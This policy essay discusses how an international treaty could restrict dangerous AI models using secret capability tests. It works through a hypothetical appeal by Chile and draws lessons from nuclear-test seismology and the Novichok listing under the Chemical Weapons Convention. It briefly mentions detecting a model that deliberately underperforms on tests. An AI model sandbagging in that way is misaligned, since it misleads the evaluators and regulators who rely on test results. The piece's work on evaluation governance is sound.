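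Most of the American lead in these averages comes from tests that outsiders can't read. DeepSeek might say that these tests favour American models. CAISI might reply that DeepSeek's model had seen the public questions in training, and that only the secret ones measure its real ability. The scores give CAISI some support. Opus led by 16 points on the non-public test that CAISI wrote, and by 17 on the one that the independent ARC Prize Foundation wrote. If CAISI had biased its own test, the lead there would probably have been larger.

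CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), about another Chinese company's model, included a private test of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail. But the centre disclosed that the test measured compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a long but useless answer could count against a model as much as a dangerous one. Z.ai could use this disclosure to challenge whether the test measures danger, without seeing the questions.

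Outsiders can also compare successive evaluations. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of hacking ability. Two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a score of 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 on the same test. Different settings might explain the gap, which would matter little in most cases. But if a treaty's threshold were 23 per cent, the gap would determine whether the treaty covered the model.

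### An appeal worked through

Suppose Chile has one leading AI company but no weapons secrets, and has joined a treaty that restricts any model able to give trained biologists substantial help with an advanced biological weapon. The evidence comes from a secret American test with 100 one-mark questions and a threshold of 60. The company's new model scores 64.

On 1 March the treaty body sends Chile the decision and gives it two weeks to appeal. The letter includes a gist with the model's scores out of 25: 13 on planning, 20 on laboratory work, 11 on production and 20 on delivery. The letter also includes the test's published method and error rates.

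Only part of the restriction applies during the appeal. The company can't let anyone download the model, because nobody could take back the copies if the appeal failed, but it can run the model on its own computers for approved customers. The restriction ends after 60 days unless the reviewers have upheld it, so the United States gains nothing by delaying. If Chile causes a delay, the reviewers can extend the deadline by the days lost.

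Three scientists hear the case. The parties elected them in advance, none is American or Chilean, and all have permission to read the test. Chile also chooses a special advocate, who works with a cleared virologist. Before the two open the secret file, the company tells them that it removed papers on weapon delivery from the training data and that the model does badly on open questions about the subject. Chile therefore doubts the 20 marks for delivery and suspects that the graders rewarded confident detail.

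The advocate checks the test run first because that is quick. The records show that the testers used the right model and the agreed questions. Earlier blind checks with harmless models gave no sign of bias, so she moves on to the grading.

The reviewers ask two specialists to mark all 100 answers again, including those marked wrong, since rechecking just the answers marked right could only lower the score. The answers are mixed with those from other models so that the specialists can't tell which are Chilean. The specialists take away seven marks for delivery answers that sounded expert but would not have worked, and add two for correct delivery answers that the first graders had marked wrong. The new score is 59.

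That is very close to 60, so it matters which side has the burden of proof. If the 100 questions are a fair sample of all those the test writers could have asked, the score has a margin of error of several points. The treaty body would need a score of at least 68 to be 95 per cent confident that the model's real ability is above the threshold, and Chile would need a score of 51 or less to be equally confident that it is below. With a score from 52 to 67, whichever side had to meet that standard would lose.

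The treaty body should bear the burden of proof, because it made the accusation and has access to the evidence. It should have to show that the model is more likely than not to be above the threshold, which it can't do with a score of 59. Requiring 95 per cent certainty would allow the release of many dangerous models. The standard shouldn't be made easier to suit governments that are especially afraid of dangerous models, because the parties should already have allowed for that fear when they set the threshold, and an easier standard would count it twice.

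The reviewers lift the restriction, and the company can release its model. They also order a regrade of every other model that scored near 60 on the same test, including those that passed, because the same grading mistake may have wrongly passed some models and wrongly failed others. If they had found that the questions themselves measured danger poorly, they would have suspended the test. The company might also claim compensation for its lost sales, though few author states would agree to a treaty that made them pay it.

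The case would be harder if the United States refused to let the reviewers read the delivery questions. The reviewers could follow the European judges and disregard those 25 answers. The model would then have 44 marks out of 75, or 59 per cent, and Chile would win without anybody learning whether the delivery answers were dangerous. It would be safer to keep the restriction for a few more weeks while another state with relevant knowledge tested the model on delivery. In case no other state would do so, the parties would have to decide in advance whether to release the model or let an author state restrict it on evidence that no reviewer had seen.

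Peru might want to challenge the opposite result. If the model had passed with a score of 56, Peru would hear about it only if the treaty body also published its clearances, and Peru would have no special access to the model. It could still test the released version, report what it found and ask the reviewers to mark the answers again. The precedents would not help Peru much, because Iran, Kadi, the detainees and Bank Mellat were all trying to escape a restriction, while Peru would be trying to impose one on someone else.

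## What states without weapons secrets can contribute

Peru would struggle to overturn a clearance once the treaty body had issued it. Peru could do more beforehand, when the parties choose the threshold, because deciding how much risk to accept doesn't require knowing how weapons are made. States like Peru could also write their own tests and improve testing methods. Two earlier treaties, on nuclear testing and chemical weapons, give some idea of how much influence this work can bring.

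### Choosing the threshold

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers, which record vibrations in the ground, could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the treaty also needed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed, and the treaty that the two countries signed with Britain later that year left underground tests legal.

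Setting a threshold for AI models requires judging how many product delays are acceptable to prevent one attack on Lima, and experts have no special authority to make that judgement.

The treaty body could let governments that haven't read a test choose its threshold by describing what would follow from each option. If it asked them only for a number, an author state could fairly object that they can't choose sensibly without knowing what the scores mean. In this invented example, developers submit 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous.

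| Threshold | Dangerous models missed (of 20) | Harmless models wrongly covered (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 120 |
| 60% | 2 | 49 |
| 70% | 5 | 10 |

A government that thinks a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful restriction should choose 70, one that puts the ratio at 30 to 1 should choose 60, and one that puts it at 99 to 1 should choose 50. None of them needs to read a question. The treaty body could ask each party to name a threshold and then adopt the median, which has as many governments above it as below. A government that wanted 70 would gain nothing by asking for 90, because the median would stay where it was. (With an average, exaggeration would pay.)

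However, the governments' choice depends on whoever fills in the table. Suppose the author state reports that a threshold of 70 would miss two dangerous models, when it would really miss five. Based on that figure, all three governments should choose 70, and the author state gets a lenient threshold without casting a vote.

The objection is partly right, because estimating the consequences may require secrets even though choosing among them doesn't. In biology, the parties could check the estimates against open trials. In nuclear weapon design, they would need a second secret-holding state, preferably a rival, to make its own estimates before seeing the first set. If both sets lead to the same choice, the parties needn't worry much about which is right. If they don't, the parties should at least know that they are deciding which expert to believe as well as which risk to accept.

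Publishing all the science would not end the argument either. A country can muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. According to Daley, opponents of a full test ban assumed that nearly everything would go right for a cheat, while supporters stressed how difficult the method would be. Both sides made technical claims, but the science alone did not determine how much difficulty to assume.

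### Writing and checking tests

States without weapons secrets also know things about harm that weapons laboratories don't. Ebola spread in Guinea for about three months before laboratories identified it in March 2014. Guinean health officials can explain how that happened and how long a deliberate release might go unnoticed in the same district. Their account would help the parties judge how much harm could follow if a test failed to catch a dangerous model. Without it, test writers might assume that every attack would take place in a city with good hospitals.

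University scientists have already built biology tests in the open, and states without weapons secrets could commission more. These states could also find better ways to draw out a model's full ability. Suppose engineers in Singapore find that letting a model write and run its own code adds ten points to its score on open chemistry questions. The treaty body could then require testers to allow this on the secret test too. A state that wanted to go easy on its own companies could no longer use the excuse that it hadn't known how to get a higher score.

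States without weapons secrets can rerun any open test and audit a secret one with planted models and statistics. A secret test of their own would give them more power. Several of them could write a biology test together, keep it from both developers and the states that hold weapons secrets, and require it for every model, including American and Chinese ones.

This would make it much easier to detect favouritism. Suppose ten models score above the threshold on the hidden test, five of them from author states. The author states' own biology test covers all five models from other states but only one of the five from author states. If origin made no difference, a split that favourable to the author states would occur about one time in 42. The author states could not easily explain it by saying that their companies train models more cautiously, because all ten models did well on the hidden test.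 The two tests might still measure different skills, so the split would justify marking the answers again but would not prove that anyone had cheated.

The states that write the tests may refuse to submit their own companies' models to questions those states can't read. If they refused, they would find it hard to explain why other states should accept such questions.

### Seismologists from countries without the bomb

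The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's weapons programme, knew how to build nuclear bombs but was not a reliable judge of how far away others could detect a test. In September 1957 the United States carried out its first fully contained underground nuclear explosion, and the commission announced that seismometers had detected it no more than 400 kilometres away. If that had been right, a test ban would have been nearly impossible to police. The commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres after scientists who knew the subject protested (Console, 2025, *The GSE Story*). Even the new figure was doubtful, because it relied on a recording in Alaska that showed many similar signals on the same day.

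Sweden, which had no nuclear weapons and wanted a ban, tried to bring together people who could judge this. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Swedish Disarmament Bid*, it called a meeting of scientists in May 1966 and expected them to come from Japan, India, Australia, Canada and possibly Italy. Seven years later, after another meeting of experts in Geneva, the Swedish defence researchers Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything definite. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate. The Geneva disarmament conference set one up, the Group of Scientific Experts, on 22 July 1976.

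Experts from 27 countries attended at least one of the group's first four sessions. Only three of those countries, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, were nuclear-weapon states under the NPT. Both of the group's chairmen were Swedish, and its secretary for all twenty years was Norwegian. A later progress report to the Conference on Disarmament, the group's parent body, listed Kenya, Peru and Zambia among the countries whose experts had presented national research.

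The group designed and tested a worldwide monitoring system. At first, each station was to send basic measurements of every signal, such as its arrival time and strength, over weather services' telex links. Full recordings were too large to send routinely, so stations would supply them on request. The first global trial took place in 1984. In 1991 participants also exchanged full recordings, and experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the data. More than 50 countries took part in the third trial, which ran from 1995 to 2000, and its prototype data centre produced bulletins listing 99,212 events.

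*NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by three Norwegian participants, Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, reports that negotiators drew heavily on this work for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty's monitoring network detected the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. The network sends its data to all members, but the treaty's secretariat doesn't rule on whether a suspicious event was a nuclear test, so governments have to decide that for themselves. Norway has its own centre for this, and its scientists give the government details that the secretariat has no mandate to provide.

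Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests is the best precedent for letting states without weapons secrets share in technical judgements, but the process was very slow. By the end of the 1960s, seismologists could probably monitor a test ban as well as governments had wanted in 1963, yet governments took almost thirty more years to agree on one. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still isn't in force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it and some haven't.

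Seismology was also much easier to share than weapon design. Earthquakes happen every day in many countries, so researchers had plenty of harmless data to practise on, and most of the data the group exchanged came from earthquakes. Seismic waves also cross borders, so a nuclear test can be recorded from another country. The United States paid for a large array of seismometers in Norway because it was a good place to record Soviet tests, and the agreement allowed open sharing of the data. After the Cold War, researchers compared the array's records with the American and Soviet ones and found that it had recorded all of both countries' tests, according to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo. Governments also had other reasons to pay for seismology, such as understanding earthquakes.

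A seismologist can learn to recognise a nuclear explosion without learning how to cause one. Sharing seismology may help a government hide a nuclear test, but it won't help it build a bomb. Some AI testing is similar. A Kenyan engineer can learn to run tests properly, or to spot a model that is deliberately underperforming, without learning anything about warheads. But an answer key on warhead design contains the knowledge that the test is meant to control. Biology falls in between, since a good laboratory test can train a vaccine researcher or an attacker.

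### Adding nerve agents to a list

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had to deal with weapon-making knowledge more directly. The convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, even if it is not on the convention's lists. These lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals states must declare and inspectors monitor. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no use except as weapons.

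When the convention opened for signature in 1993, Schedule 1 did not include Novichoks, nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed during the Cold War. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not raise them in the negotiations. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that these governments feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new kind of weapon. Russia has always denied working on Novichoks. Much of the public information about them came from former participants in the Soviet programme, especially the chemist Vil Mirzayanov, according to SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats*.

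In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which rejected the accusation. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, collected its own samples, and several laboratories independently confirmed Britain's identification of the poison.

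*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) traces the proposals to change the schedules. Guatemala was the first state to suggest a change. On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands formally proposed adding two large families of Novichoks. In late November Russia proposed five additions, which overlapped with the joint proposal but also included chemicals that the United States had studied as possible weapons during the Cold War.

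The OPCW's director-general assessed both proposals against the convention's published criteria for Schedule 1. In January 2019 the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, recommended the joint proposal, and Russia dissociated itself from the decision. In February the council rejected the Russian proposal, largely because the OPCW's technical staff had found that one of its five additions did not meet the criteria. Russia then objected to the joint proposal, calling it "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view", as Arms Control Today reported. Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian proposal. Because of these objections, both proposals went to the full conference of the parties under the convention's rules.

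Russia wanted to merge the two proposals, but the three sponsors refused. In September Russia dropped the addition that had failed the assessment. On 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals together by consensus, and the new entries took effect in June 2020.

Most of the governments present had never had a chemical weapons programme. They could still take part because the criteria were public and an international staff had applied them to both an American and a Russian proposal. Russia lost a fifth of its package because of that staff's judgement. The parties also listed whole families of chemicals, so they did not have to establish exactly which ones the Soviet Union had made.

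The evidence was still weak. Kelle writes that when the director-general asked for scientific advice in 2018, the open literature contained no verifiable data on how toxic the chemicals were. The parties could act on weak evidence because the OPCW's scientific advisers reportedly found no peaceful uses for Novichoks, so listing a harmless one would have hurt hardly anyone. A leading AI model has millions of peaceful uses, so its developer's government would demand much better evidence before agreeing to restrict it.

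The new list was also incomplete. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent that was not on any of the schedules, although its structure combined features of several chemicals the parties had just added. The general ban still covered it. An AI treaty would need a similar general rule for dangers that its test writers had not anticipated.

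The long silence about Novichoks before 2018 may be the more important warning. Governments that knew about them kept them off the list by not mentioning them. States writing a secret AI test could likewise leave out a route to a weapon because even a confidential question about it would reveal too much to the graders. They might have good reasons, but no other party would know about the gap.

### What the AI institutes do now

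The closest thing AI has to the Group of Scientific Experts is a network of government testing bodies. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, and seven of the ten members are not nuclear-weapon states.

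The network ran three joint exercises in its first eight months of testing, whereas the seismologists took eight years to hold their first global trial. American, British and Singaporean experts led the network's first exercise in November 2024, using one of Meta's Llama models.

The second exercise, published in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The participants gave two openly available models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. Both the strength of the models' safeguards and the agreement between AI and human graders varied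 by language. Kenya could offer people able to tell whether a Swahili answer was dangerous or just badly translated, which an American weapons laboratory probably couldn't.

The same nine participants carried out the third exercise, published in July 2025. It tested agents (AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using software tools) for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. The participants were more interested in how to run such tests than in the scores. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says the AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests.

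These exercises gave the institutes practice in running the same test in several places, though none of them tested weapons knowledge. The network (NAAIMES, 2026) has since published a guide to running an evaluation, tracking the results and finding faults in it.

The United States does not appear among the participants in the second and third exercises, but it is still a member of the network. Its testing centre, CAISI, hosted the other members in San Diego in December 2025. NIST (2026), the centre's parent body, reported that the preliminary consensus there reflected many of CAISI's efforts, and promised that CAISI would keep advocating for American interests in the network. The other members may have thought the American methods were good, or they may have deferred to the United States. An outsider would need to know what they proposed, and what happened to those proposals, to tell which.

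The European Commission has legal powers that the network lacks. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, including American ones. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. France is the only one of the EU's 27 member states that has nuclear weapons.

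The Commission has no weapons laboratory. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with AI safety, including one part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Contractors should be able to handle much of the biology. For warhead design the Commission would probably have to ask France, which might answer that the NPT forbids it to share such knowledge with German or Polish officials.

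The United Nations General Assembly decided in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI, and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 over American objections. The members summarise existing research but do not test models, and their mandate excludes military AI. Such a panel could help governments compare public accounts of how AI might cause harm, but it could not check a secret test.

### Staff, access and influence

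Data is of little use to a government that has nobody to analyse it. Cai and Guan (2026), two scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, argue in *The Differentiated Global South* that it is easy to add developing countries to a list of signatories but much harder to enable them to evaluate models themselves. The 22 leaders who called in September for control of the most advanced models also wanted every region to have access to expertise. Small countries could share a testing institute, much as the five Nordic countries have worked together to detect nuclear tests for more than fifty years.

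States without weapons secrets would still depend on others for access to the models. In 1976 the American defence agency that paid for the Norwegian array told its hosts it would shrink the array because its priorities had changed. The Norwegians responded by helping to design a smaller array, which other countries used as a template. An institute that a developer shuts out has fewer alternatives, because it can't test a model without access to it. It could practise on openly released models, but these may be weaker than the ones it most needs to test. The treaty should therefore give testers a right of access like the Commission's, so that companies can't reserve their models for the institutes they like.

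More participants also mean more places where dangerous material could leak. If ten institutes each hold a full copy of a sensitive biology test, and each has a 2 per cent chance of a leak in a given year, the chance that at least one copy leaks that year is about 18 per cent. If each institute instead writes and keeps only a tenth of the questions, a leak is just as likely, but a leak from one institute exposes only a tenth of the test. Even a test drawn entirely from public sources would need this protection.

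Taking part can also hurt a government's position. An author state could point to the Kenyan and Peruvian scientists on a committee as evidence that everyone had approved the test, even if it had ignored all their advice. Before sending anyone, a government should ask which decisions its experts can change. The treaty body should publish the experts' proposals and the reasons for rejecting any, with sensitive details removed, and let experts who disagree with a test sign a dissent.

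The parties should also make the threshold expire every few years unless they vote to renew it. This would preserve the kind of leverage that NPT members gave up in 1995 when they extended the treaty indefinitely.
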